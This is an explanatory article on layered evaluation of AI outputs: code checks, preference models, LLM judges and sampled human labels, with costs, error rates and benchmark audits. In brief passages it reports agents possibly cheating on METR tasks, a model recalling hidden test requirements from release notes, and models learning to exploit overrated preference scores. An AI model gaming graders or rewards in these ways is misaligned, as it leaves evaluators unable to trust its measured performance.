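# Combining automatic checks, learned preference models and human labels to evaluate AI outputs

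## What are the layers, and what is the evaluation for?

Evaluating an AI system means judging whether its outputs are correct, whether they follow the operator's rules, and whether they are better than another system's. For small systems, having people read the outputs still works well. But a chat assistant at a large company can write more in a day than the staff could read in a month, so evaluators leave most of the judging to software. This includes ordinary code that applies fixed rules and AI models that predict the verdict a person would give. People then label only a small share of the outputs, and most of the difficulty is in choosing that share and knowing what the labels can be used for.

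Take a support assistant that handles refunds for an online shop. Last week it wrote 10,000 answers, and the shop wants to know whether they were any good.

### Three layers

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a practical guide that the AI company Anthropic published in January 2026, divides graders into code-based, model-based and human ones. (An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as looking up an order, as well as writing text.) One of the guide's worked examples, a refund request, is easy to apply to the shop.

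An automatic check is a fixed rule or program that passes, fails or scores an output. For a refund, a few lines of code can check whether the database lists the refund as processed, the assistant verified the customer's identity, the amount stayed under $100 and the conversation ended within ten turns. Querying the database is more reliable than trusting the assistant's own account, because an assistant can say it has booked a flight when no reservation exists. These checks cost almost nothing to run and give the same result every time.

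Code checks typically err by passing bad answers that satisfy the rule. Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, ran 17 models through 500 simulated support conversations. Their code tested whether the model had used every required tool, whether it had recovered after calling a tool it did not have, and whether the conversation had ended. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 90.6% of the time. Five AI judges, which also graded criteria such as adherence to company procedure and invented actions, passed the same model on between 34% and 59% of the conversations. A failed check ruled out a pass from any judge, so the judges could only be stricter than the code. These results don't show how much stricter they should have been, but the harshest and mildest judges differed by 25 points on the same conversations, so at least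 some of the judges' pass rates must be far from correct.

Those judges belong to the middle layer, the machine raters, of which there are two main kinds. A preference model learns from many human comparisons of the form "this answer is better than that one" and then scores new answers. An LLM judge is a large language model given written instructions to grade an output or choose between two. In the refund case, the instructions might ask whether the reply showed empathy, whether it explained the resolution clearly, and whether the shop's actual refund policy supports what it said. No simple rule can answer these questions. An LLM judge is more flexible, but Anthropic warns that its verdicts can vary from run to run and that someone has to calibrate it against human judgments. A machine rater can also be consistently too strict or too lenient, which can't be detected from its scores alone.

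Human reviewers can read the whole conversation, consult the customer's records and notice a problem nobody wrote a rule for. Evaluators therefore usually treat a human label, or the majority of several, as the correct answer, called the reference label. But reviewers disagree with one another and overlook things. In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025), an expert auditor set the reference labels for 522 summaries of support cases. A judge built on GPT-4o (2024) matched the auditor's labels more closely than ordinary annotators did on almost every measure, and worked about 15 times faster.

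Prices vary widely between layers and within them. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) collected 5,003 verdicts from each of several machine raters, with every verdict covering one criterion of one output. The price per 1,000 verdicts ranged from $0.013 for Jev, which returns probabilities over a fixed list of answers and writes no text, to $4.11 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) gives a low-end price for human labels. Crowd workers paid about $12 an hour labelled short TikTok comments for 8.3 cents each, compared with 0.1 cents each for GPT-5.2. At the high end, *Metric Match* (2026) puts labelling by oncologists at up to $500 an hour.

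The table applies these rates to the shop's 10,000 answers. The figures are rough because they assume that the machines check three criteria per answer and that one human reader spends two minutes on each answer.

| Rater | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks | close to nothing | seconds to minutes |
| Jev | $0.40 | 3 minutes |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $25 | 10 hours |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $123 | 1.5 hours |
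| Crowd worker at $12 an hour | $4,000 | 333 working hours |
| Specialist at $500 an hour | $167,000 | 333 working hours |

Gaps this wide make Anthropic's general advice unsurprising. It recommends deterministic graders (fixed code) where possible, LLM graders where necessary or where flexibility helps, and human graders used judiciously. The guide reserves systematic human studies for calibrating LLM judges and for subjective outputs, where human consensus is the only standard. This is a sensible order for spending money, but how many answers people should read, and which ones, still depends on the kinds of error the shop can tolerate.

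### False accepts, false rejects, bias and variance

A rater makes a false accept when it passes a bad answer and a false reject when it fails a good one. These errors are rarely equally harmful. For example, passing an answer with an invented refund deadline misleads a customer, while failing a good answer wastes two minutes of a reviewer's time.

Raters also differ in which kind of mistake they make more often, which an overall agreement rate doesn't show. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) tested a judge built on GPT-6-astra on 300 machine-written explanations of why an image persuades. In 79% of the cases where the judge and the human majority disagreed, the judge had rejected an explanation that people accepted. When the judge accepted an explanation, people agreed 96% of the time. With a judge like that, an evaluator could keep the judge's acceptances and have people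 recheck only the rejections.

Bias and variance are errors in an average. Suppose that 1,000 of the shop's 10,000 answers are bad. A judge that passes 300 of the bad ones and fails 300 of the good ones will give the correct error rate of 10%, even though 600 of its verdicts are wrong. Usually the two kinds of mistake don't fully cancel, and the difference is bias, an error in one direction that stays the same size however many answers the judge scores.

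Variance is how much an estimate changes from one random sample to another. If the shop has people label 200 answers picked at random, the share of bad ones will usually fall between 6% and 14%. More labels narrow that range. So a small human sample gives an average with high variance but little bias (if the reviewers are competent), while machine scores on all 10,000 answers give one with almost no variance but an unknown bias.

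The bias can be large. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi et al., 2026) describes a live support assistant that answers questions about referral bonuses. Four LLM judges graded the same answers for hallucinations, defined as claims the evidence did not support or breaches of the response rules. They put the deployed model's rate at 8.6%, 9.5%, 1.5% and 1.7%. Grading more answers would not have made these rates agree. Yet all four judges found fewer hallucinations in the deployed model than in the alternative it was compared with, because a judge that is too strict tends to be too strict with both. A biased judge may therefore be good enough for choosing between two systems but useless for telling a regulator one system's error rate.

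### Three purposes

The shop might want a verdict on each answer, so that it can write to every customer who got a wrong one. It might want the share of answers that were good, to decide whether to keep the assistant. Or it might want training data for a preference model that will grade next month's answers. Using one set of human labels for all three purposes usually fails.

Suppose the reviewers have time to read 500 answers. If the shop wants verdicts, they should read the answers with the least certain machine ratings, because a person is most likely to change the result there. Perhaps 200 of the 500 turn out to be bad, and 200 customers get a correction. That 40% is far above the assistant's error rate because the reviewers read the hard cases. To estimate the average, they should read 500 answers drawn at random. They would find about 50 bad ones and could report an error rate of 10%,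 give or take 2.6 points, but the other 950 or so bad answers would stay uncorrected.

The number of readers per answer also depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A verdict on a particular answer has to be right about that answer, so second and third opinions are often worthwhile. When estimating an average, labeling a new answer usually improves precision more than getting another opinion on one already labeled.

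Neither set of 500 would help much in training a preference model, which learns from people's choices between two answers to the same question. If two answers both pass, those labels don't show which one people prefer. The pairs also don't need to mirror ordinary traffic, because they are used to train the model. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) similarly distinguishes human labels that are themselves the quantity an evaluator wants to estimate from human labels used to improve a model's predictions.

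Stoianov and colleagues collected human labels separately for different jobs:

- To test their hallucination judge's verdicts, they used 1,025 answers with at least three reviews each. The judge caught 74% of the answers in which at least one reviewer had flagged an error, and 83% of its own flags matched a reviewer's.
- To estimate how often the live assistant made a critical error, assessors reviewed 722 stretches of real conversation. The rate was 0.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3% to 1.6%, comfortably below the 5% the team had set as its limit.
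- For comparisons, three annotators chose the better answer in each of 1,500 pairs. The team used these to calibrate an LLM judge and did not train a preference model on them, but a preference model would need labels of the same form.

Their comparison judge also shows how a sound measurement can serve the wrong purpose. The judge agreed fairly well with the human choices. The company wanted the assistant to resolve conversations, but the team used the judge to compare how closely two versions of the assistant matched model answers in content and style. One version won 74% of the decided comparisons, but with real customers it closed only 78.6% of conversations without a human operator, while the other version closed 84.4%.

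### In sequence or in parallel

Evaluators combine the layers in two ways. The first is to run them in sequence, so that each layer settles what it can and passes on the rest. Suppose the shop's automatic checks fail 600 of the 10,000 answers. The other 9,400 go to an LLM judge, which returns a confident verdict on 8,500, and people read the remaining 900. That takes 30 hours, compared with 333 hours to read all 10,000. Passing an output to a more expensive rater because the cheaper one is not confident enough is called escalation, and the shop has to decide how much confidence to require.

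*HAS-Bench* (2026), a test of systems in which people and AI agents work together, follows this order for its first two layers. Code computes whatever can be determined from the state of the task, and an LLM judge grades only the rest, such as the quality of an interaction. The human layer departs from this order. Two reviewers independently label a sample of the judge's verdicts, and a third resolves their disagreements.

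A sequence saves a great deal of money, but it is less clear whether it makes the verdicts more accurate. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated sequences in which a cheap machine rater passed its doubtful cases to an LLM judge. The best sequence beat the strongest single rater by only 2.7 percentage points, even with the cut-off chosen in hindsight. People at the end of the sequence might improve accuracy more, since they don't necessarily make the same mistakes as the machines, but they can't correct the judge's confident errors, because those answers never reach them.

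In parallel, the machine scores every answer and people label a sample chosen regardless of those scores. The shop would run its judge on all 10,000 answers and have reviewers read 300 of them at random. If the reviewers find a rate of bad answers 4 percentage points higher than the judge's on those 300, the shop can use that gap as an estimate of the judge's bias and correct the overall average. Kim treats this as a sampling design in which the evaluator fixes each answer's chance of human review in advance. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general setup with a cheap, weak rater and an expensive, strong one. The weak rater can be a simple rule, and the strong one can be a bigger model instead of a person.

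A common shortcut is to compare the judge with people once and then rely on the judge alone. Kim objects that this discards the human ratings after the comparison, and that good overall agreement can hide poor agreement on particular topics. In one study Kim cites, agreement between experts and LLMs on 21 aspects of empathic communication ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful version of the shortcut at the digital bank Nubank. The team relies on an LLM judge only if its agreement with humans is above a minimum level, and then tests each promising version of the assistant on live customers. They report that the offline scores tracked the live results closely. Kim's objection is weaker there because live testing provides a second check, and strongest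 in fields such as medicine, where people don't want to discover failures through live use.

The ideas are older than AI evaluation. Survey statisticians have long taken a cheap measurement on a whole sample and an expensive one on part of it, and the practice of weighting each observation according to its chance of selection goes back to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson. In the 1950s, character-recognition engineers let classifiers leave doubtful characters unidentified. In the 1920s, the psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out how to turn people's choices between pairs of things into positions on a scale, which is close to what a preference model does today.

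Running the layers in sequence suits a team that wants verdicts, and running them in parallel suits one that wants an average. Teams with a system in daily use generally want both. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a study of deployed agents, reports that 74% of the 31 respondents on evaluation methods used human checks, 52% used LLM judges and 42% used rules, with many using more than one. Among the teams interviewed in depth, all those with an LLM judge also used human review. They sent low-confidence cases to experts, who also checked a random share of the high-confidence ones.

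## What can automatic checks settle, and what do they miss?

An automatic check can settle a question if someone can write down the right answer in advance or write a program that recognises it. For example, a check can establish whether a refund reached the database, but not whether an apology sounded sincere. Evaluators usually care about something broader, such as whether the answer was any good, and most of the trouble with checks comes from treating their results as the answer to that broader question.

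### The main kinds

Exact match passes an output only if it is identical to the stored answer. This works for an order number, but it fails "$40" when the stored answer is "$40.00". Evaluators therefore often switch to fuzzy matching, which may ignore capitals and spacing, tolerate rounding or accept text that differs by a character or two. These looser rules can pass wrong answers. A rule that allows a one-character difference would accept "15 days" when the stored answer is "14 days".

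Even careful matching rules miss many correct answers. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) ran three rule-based checkers on 750 answers to maths problems whose solutions are hard to compare automatically. The strictest checker accepted 10% of the correct answers, another 39% and the best 68%. But the answers each checker accepted were correct at least 96% of the time.

Unit tests run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how this works in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) with 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. Some of the tests fail on the original code and pass once the problem is fixed. Others pass both before and after the fix, to confirm that it hasn't broken anything else.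 A patch (a proposed change to the code) must pass all of them. Passing shows that the code works on the tested inputs, but not that it works on any others.

Static analysis inspects code without running it. A sample grading setup in Anthropic's guide uses three such programs, which look for style faults, mismatched data types and known security weaknesses. They can very reliably find the faults they are written to detect, but code without those faults can still do the wrong thing.

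For agents, the most useful check is often on the final state of the environment, like the shop's database query. A state check can show that the action happened, but it can show that the customer wanted it only if someone has recorded what the customer wanted.

Checks on format and length are the most dependable, because they only test whether a reply follows a stated rule. A program can count words or confirm that a reply contains a required legal notice. The result leaves little to dispute, though people may still disagree about whether the rule is worth having.

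Small classifiers for banned content are a borderline case because they are trained models, but once the cut-off is fixed they work like any other low-compute pass-or-fail check. A word list can show that an answer contains a particular slur. A classifier can also catch a threat made in ordinary words, although it may miss threats unlike those in its training data.

### What gets through

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examines whether AI-written patches that pass SWE-bench's tests are good enough to merge. (METR is a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, and a PR, or pull request, is a patch submitted for review.) Four maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written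 patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them, so METR scaled the AI results to allow for strict or inconsistent reviewing. After that adjustment, about half of the AI-written patches that passed the tests would still not have been merged.

Some patches were rejected only for being verbose or ignoring the project's coding standards. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't solve the reported problem, which the tests were supposed to rule out. The AI systems, released between mid-2024 and late 2025, had one attempt each and, unlike human contributors, couldn't respond to a reviewer. So the result is better evidence about the tests than about the limits of the models.

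A filter for bad outputs has the same weakness. Suppose 5% of 10,000 outputs are bad, and the filter catches 60% of the bad ones and wrongly rejects 1% of the good ones.

| | Bad | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 300 | 95 | 395 |
| Passed | 200 | 9,405 | 9,605 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The filter wrongly rejects 95 good outputs, which is 24% of its 395 rejections, and it passes 9,605 outputs, of which 200 (about 2.1%) are bad. It is still worthwhile, because it cuts the rate of bad outputs from 5% to about 2.1% while rejecting only 1% of the good ones.

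But the 200 that remain are the ones this filter can't detect, not a random selection of the original 500. Running it again would remove none of them, and a second filter built on similar rules would probably catch far fewer than 60%. The filter's record doesn't show that they exist, so someone has to read a sample of what passed.

The share of rejections that are wrong also depends on how common bad outputs are. If only 1% of the outputs were bad, the same filter would reject 60 bad ones and 99 good ones, so 62% of its rejections would be wrong. As a team improves its assistant, this share will rise even though the filter hasn't changed.

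### Good work that fails

Benchmarks have a version of this problem, because the same grader bug matters more as systems improve. Suppose a grader wrongly fails 10% of correct answers. A system that is right 20% of the time scores 18%, and only 2 of its 82 failures per hundred tasks come from the grader's errors. A system that is right 90% of the time scores 81%, and 9 of its 19 failures come from the grader's errors.

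CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from the original code and data. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%, and later 95%. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, published by the benchmark's maintainers in December 2025, attributes most of the gain to a change of scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Replacing the maintainers' scaffold with Anthropic's less restrictive one raised the score to 78%, and correcting the grading added the other 17 points.

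One of the bugs failed an answer of 96.12 because the grader expected 96.124991. The maintainers had run each task three times by hand and accepted any answer within the range predicted from those runs. When all three runs gave the same result, the range was a single number, so the grader rejected rounded answers. Other task descriptions had more than one reasonable reading. The maintainers regraded eight tasks by hand as correct and dropped a ninth because its dataset was no longer online. These cases had been much harder to spot when the maintainers built the benchmark and the best agents scored around 20%.

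Opus 4.5 also failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, after finding a loophole in the booking policy. Anthropic considers the model's solution better for the user than the expected one. An airline might disagree, but the grader had no criteria for deciding between the two views because its designers hadn't anticipated the solution.

A faulty check can also rank systems in the wrong order. Anthropic reports that METR found several tasks in its own benchmark that told agents to reach a stated score, while the grader required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instruction scored lower than models that ignored it. In a wider repair of the benchmark, described in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR removed 15 of the 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 more, generally because the description was confusing, the task was easy to cheat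 on or the scoring was wrong.

The two available figures for how common such faults are in SWE-bench Verified appear contradictory. OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of 138 problems that its o3 model often failed, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. In one problem, the tests call a function named `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task, so a working solution that uses any other name crashes. METR had maintainers review failed patches for 27 problems and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one.

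These figures are compatible. OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing, so bad tests should be more common among them, and the 82 flawed problems it found are about 16% of the whole benchmark. METR asked whether a maintainer would merge the patch, which is a harder standard than whether it works. Finding one case in 27 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 19%.

Over-strict tests can also fail solutions that follow the task description while passing a model that has seen the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't call for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes.

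OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. Some tests were again too strict, while others were so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. Human reviewers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the AI-assisted review.

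### Gate, weighted score or flag

The harm a faulty check does depends on what happens to outputs that fail it. A check used as a gate rejects the output. A check in a weighted score takes off some points, which the output can make up on other parts of the score. A check used as a flag only sends the output to another rater.

If the shop checks for the words "refund issued" and the assistant writes "your money is on its way", a gate rejects a good answer. A weighted score might deduct one point out of five. A flag sends the answer to an LLM judge or a person for review, and it passes.

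Gates suit checks that are almost never wrong when they report a failure and that test something essential. If the database has no record of the refund, a courteous reply should not make up for that, but in a weighted score it could. Brittle checks make poor gates, and using several in a row is worse. Ten checks that each wrongly reject 1% of good outputs will together reject nearly 10% of them, if their mistakes are independent.

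Flagging outputs for a person to review, instead of rejecting them automatically, avoids most of that loss but takes reading time. In the filter example, a person who spends two minutes on each of the 395 rejections would need about 13 hours and would recover up to 95 good outputs. This review wouldn't catch the 200 bad outputs that passed the filter.

It makes sense to flag a maths checker's rejections for review, because only its acceptances are reliable. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a grader in which a rule checks every answer and a model re-examines only those the rule rejects. This combination recognised about 3 percentage points more of the correct answers than the rule alone, and over 98% of the answers it accepted were right. The model alone sometimes recognised fewer, because small models can overthink easy cases.

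An automatic check can be much cruder when it only flags outputs for review than when it decides the result. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, keyword searches and LLMs pick out runs in which an agent may have cheated, staff add others by hand, and several people then decide whether to change the score. A keyword match shouldn't disqualify a run, but it is a reasonable way to choose which runs to read. In OpenAI's SWE-Bench Pro audit, an automated filter similarly flagged 286 tasks, and five engineers reviewed each one. The other 445 didn't get that review, so the audit's 30% estimate of faulty tasks leaves out any faults the filter missed.

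### Adding checks to a preference score

Preference models can accept too many wrong answers, which is nearly the opposite of the weakness of strict rules. Tao and colleagues used the same 750 maths answers to test a preference model trained for mathematics. At its most lenient setting, it accepted 92% of the correct answers, but about a third of everything it accepted was wrong. Several teams have therefore tried to combine strict rules with preference models.

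*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) adds a preference model's score to the results of up to two verifiers, all with equal weight. One verifier finds the factual claims on which two answers differ, gathers evidence about them and scores each answer. The other picks out firm requirements in the user's request, such as a word limit, then writes and runs a short program to test each one. Only the second verifier is an automatic check in the strict sense, although an LLM writes its rules.

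With GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, running the verifiers, the system picked the better of two answers 72.5% of the time. The preference model alone managed 56.5% and GPT-4o mini alone 45.9%. To find out what each verifier added, the team replaced it with a plain score from the same LLM:

| Version | RM-Bench (chat) | JudgeBench (knowledge) | IFBench (following requirements) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both verifiers | 73.1% | 68.2% | 75.5% |
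| No fact verifier | 54.0% | 52.9% | 73.6% |
| No requirement verifier | 74.7% | 66.2% | 60.4% |
| Neither | 55.4% | 58.8% | 58.8% |

Each verifier added roughly 15 to 19 points on the kind of question it was built for and very little elsewhere. On RM-Bench, the requirement verifier slightly lowered the score. Choosing the right verifier is therefore important, and Peng and colleagues got better results on all three test sets when they chose by hand instead of letting the LLM choose.

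Tao and colleagues found that simply blending the two signals made training unstable, and used the rule to divide answers into two bands instead. Their aim was to train a model by having it write several answers to each problem and rewarding the better ones. If an answer fails the rule and has preference score s, its reward is

−α + 2α(s − min)/(max − min)

where min and max are the lowest and highest preference scores among the failing answers to that problem. For an answer that passes, the reward is

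1 − β + 2β(s − min)/(max − min)

with min and max taken from the passing answers. If α and β are both 0.1, failing answers get between −0.1 and 0.1, and passing answers between 0.9 and 1.1. Suppose a wrong but fluent answer has a preference score of 8 and a clumsy correct one has a score of 2. If passing the rule is worth one point, a plain sum puts the wrong answer ahead by 8 to 3. With the bands, the correct answer always wins.

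The preference score is still useful within each band. When every answer to a hard problem fails, the rule gives them all zero, and the model has nothing to learn from. The preference score separates these answers by how close each one came to being correct.

In the main experiment, Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small 2025 model, on 2,000 problems with easily checked answers, then tested it on problems with hard-to-check answers, using GPT-4o as the grader. The model scored 57.1 when trained with the rule alone, 54.6 with the preference model alone, and 66.3 with both. Ranking the failing answers helped more than ranking the passing ones, and a preference model ten times larger brought no clear benefit. When the training problems were also hard to check, the combination's lead over the rule alone shrank from 9.2 points to 2.3. One reason may be that the bands preserve the rule's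 mistakes, since a correct answer that fails the rule still ranks below every answer that passes.

A plain sum worked for Peng and colleagues but not for Tao and colleagues, probably because Peng and colleagues used it only to choose between finished answers, including when they selected training examples. Tao and colleagues trained a model directly on the score, which gives the model many opportunities to learn whatever the preference model scores too highly.

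Checks can also predict human preferences without a preference model. *SWE-IF* (2025) pairs each of 30 instructions about code with a fixed program that verifies it, and tests 31 language models on both following the instructions and writing code that works. A score combining the two matched human preferences best, and following instructions distinguished the models most. Some of the objections from METR's maintainers, such as breaches of a project's coding standards, could probably become checks too. It is harder to write a rule for whether a patch solves the assigned problem.

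## How does a model learn human preferences, and how far can its scores be trusted?

It is hard to write a rule for whether an apology sounds sincere, but most people can say which of two apologies they prefer. Preference models and LLM judges predict these choices. They are often right, but their errors follow patterns that average accuracy can hide.

### From choices to scores

Suppose the shop trains a preference model on several thousand of its reviewers' choices, and A and B are two replies to the same refund question. People aren't perfectly consistent, so the model predicts the chance that a person prefers A over B.

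The usual way to do this comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. The Bradley-Terry model gives each reply a positive strength w and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = w_A / (w_A + w_B)

A reply with three times the strength of its rival therefore wins three times out of four. A neural network can output negative numbers as well as positive ones, so it is convenient to write each strength as w = e^s, where s is the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(s_A) gives

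P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

The chance that a person prefers output A to output B is the logistic function of A's score minus B's. It is 50% when the scores are equal and approaches 100% as A's score rises further above B's. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the chance is 69%.

Training needs a measure of how wrong a prediction was, called the loss. Here it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice:

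loss = −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected) = ln(1 + e^(s_rejected − s_chosen))

The loss is 0.37 if the reviewer chose A and 1.17 if the reviewer chose B. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over all pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this amounts to logistic regression on score differences.

Training follows the slope of the loss, so each label raises the chosen reply's score and lowers the rejected one's in proportion to the probability the model had given to the rejected reply being chosen. That probability is 0.31 if the reviewer chose A and 0.69 if the reviewer chose B. If 69 of 100 people choose A, the changes cancel (69 × 0.31 = 31 × 0.69) and the gap between the scores stays at 0.8. With enough labels and a flexible enough network, the predicted probabilities should therefore match the shares of people who choose each reply.

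The network is usually a converted language model. A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and, after each one, computes a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. Its final layer turns the list into probabilities for the next token. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a common way to turn a language model into a scorer: replace the final layer with one that reduces the list to a single number by a weighted sum, and train only those weights. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, similarly leave the language model unchanged. They join the question and the answer into one text and keep the list from the last token, which they need to compute only once per answer. Training the whole network takes more computation but can teach it distinctions that the original lists don't capture.

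The choice of starting language model also affects what a preference model can learn to judge. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained preference models from several language models and found differences even between versions of the same model family.

Only differences between scores for the same question are meaningful. Adding 5 to the scores of both refund replies changes neither the model's prediction nor its loss, and the constant added can differ for each question. A reply that scores 3 on a delivery question is therefore not necessarily better than one that scores 1 on a refund question. No particular score means "good enough" either, because one reply wins the comparison even when both are bad. To judge from the scores whether a reply is acceptable, the shop would still need people to label some replies as acceptable or not.

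### What one score leaves out

The formula assumes each reply has one score for everybody. Suppose 60% of the shop's customers like short replies and 40% like detailed ones, and each group picks its favourite kind 90% of the time. Across all customers, the short reply wins 58% of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1). A model with one score per reply can fit that 58%, but it is wrong about both groups, who pick the short reply 90% and 10% of the time. Its average loss is 0.68, barely better than the 0.69 from predicting 50% every time, while a model given each customer's group would get 0.33.

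Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) proved in *MiCRo* that when preferences come from a mixture of groups, a single Bradley-Terry score has a minimum error that no choice of scoring function can remove. More data or a larger network can't bring the error below this minimum, which is higher when the groups' preferences differ more.

MiCRo trains several scoring heads on one frozen language model, plus a small network called a router that decides how much weight each head gets for a given question. The router then learns from about 50 examples per quality, each stating what the user wants, such as scientific rigour. On a test set covering nine qualities, MiCRo predicted 82.2% of the choices, compared with 65.9% for a single score. The single score predicted 88% of the choices on humour, but when the user wanted rigour, it ranked the less rigorous answer higher two times out of three.

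That gap is probably close to the largest a team could expect, because Shen and colleagues had removed the training pairs on which all the qualities favoured the same answer, and had given the user's stated wishes to their router but not to the single-score model. When they trained both on a much larger general collection of preferences, the single score reached 80.0% and MiCRo 81.1%. So one score may be adequate for ordinary traffic, where a good answer is usually good in several ways at once, but may work poorly where customers want opposite things.

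A single score also doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that, when the data don't record who made each choice, Bradley-Terry training in effect ranks answers by how often people choose them over others. If 60 customers slightly prefer a reply without an allergy warning and 40 badly need the warning, the reply without it gets the higher score.

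Other designs keep some of the disagreement. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* proposes a set of scorers in which the share that favours an answer matches the share of people who do. Wang and colleagues replace the single score with a distribution of possible scores, which tends to develop separate peaks as human raters disagree more. Either method could show the shop that a reply divides its customers, but the shop would still have to decide which customers to please.

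### Language models as judges

An LLM judge needs no training on preferences. The evaluator gives it the question, one or two answers, the criteria and the verdict format, and can change the criteria by editing a sentence. The method spread after 2023, when Zheng and colleagues introduced the test set MT-Bench alongside Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. According to *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026), that work established LLM judges as a scalable substitute for collecting human preferences. It also documented the judges' weaknesses, including sensitivity to the order of the answers and a bias toward longer ones.

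Evaluators can also fine-tune a judge by training it further on examples of judging. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. A stronger "teacher" model writes explanations and verdicts for pairs whose right answer is known. The judge then learns to imitate the explanations that ended in the right verdict, or to favour them over those that ended in the wrong one.

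Judges cost more to run because they write text, often at length, while a preference model reads the answer once and outputs a number. *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* compares two models from 2025 on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. It reports that a preference model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights) scored 82% while producing a single token per answer. OpenAI's o3-mini, set to reason at length, scored 80.9% and used at least thousands of tokens per pair. Judges are more flexible and explain their verdicts in writing, though the explanation may not be the real cause of the verdict.

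Collecting human labels can help more than adding judges. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of which advertisements people find acceptable in chatbot answers, one small model trained on human choices predicted those choices better than a majority vote of eight prompted judges. Five of the judges mostly agreed with one another, so their votes were far from independent.

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied why judges disagree. They had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 separate qualities such as clarity and detail. Even when two judges chose different overall winners, they agreed on 86% of the single-quality comparisons. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans, yet all 19 found the same plan more specific, and nearly all found the other more insightful. The judges differed in how much weight they gave each quality.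 One judge, Gemma-3-27B, gave empathy more weight than correctness, which could be a problem for a shop that needs answers to state its refund deadlines correctly.

When judges chose different winners, their agreement on which answer was more factually accurate fell to 64%, so gaps in their knowledge also contribute to the disagreement.

Cao and colleagues then kept each judge's verdicts on the 87 qualities and learned new weights for them from reference labels, using the same logistic function as a preference model. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. With 256 labels per dataset, the new weights worked better than fine-tuning for all four judges tested, but fine-tuning worked better for three of them when it used all the training data. The full version takes 174 calls per pair because it asks about each quality in both answer orders, while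 a version with six qualities takes 12.

### How accurate are they now?

RewardBench 2 is a widely used test of both kinds of machine rater. In most of its 1,865 questions, the rater must pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Other questions, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have several right answers. These test whether the score gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones.

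In Malik and colleagues' results, the preference model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored highest, at 84.1%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, scored 79.5%. Gemini was better on mathematics, by 90% to 78%, while the preference model was better at spotting off-topic answers, by 98% to 81%. Both were weak at checking precise instructions, where the preference model scored 66% and Gemini 62%, although a few lines of code can perfectly check an instruction such as "Answer without the letter u".

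In *CLM-as-a-Judge*, Nandakishore (2026) tested four raters on several datasets in October 2026. One of the datasets, RM-Bench, uses answers that differ subtly in content and also varies their style.

| Rater | RewardBench 2 (chance 25%) | RM-Bench (chance 50%) | JudgeBench (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B (preference model) | 87.6% | 92.3% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3-32B (LLM judge) | 73.2% | 72.6% | 61.5% |
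| Qwen3-8B (LLM judge) | 67.5% | 67.6% | 61.1% |
| CLM-v0.1-8B (embedding model) | 35.1% | 50.8% | 47.5% |

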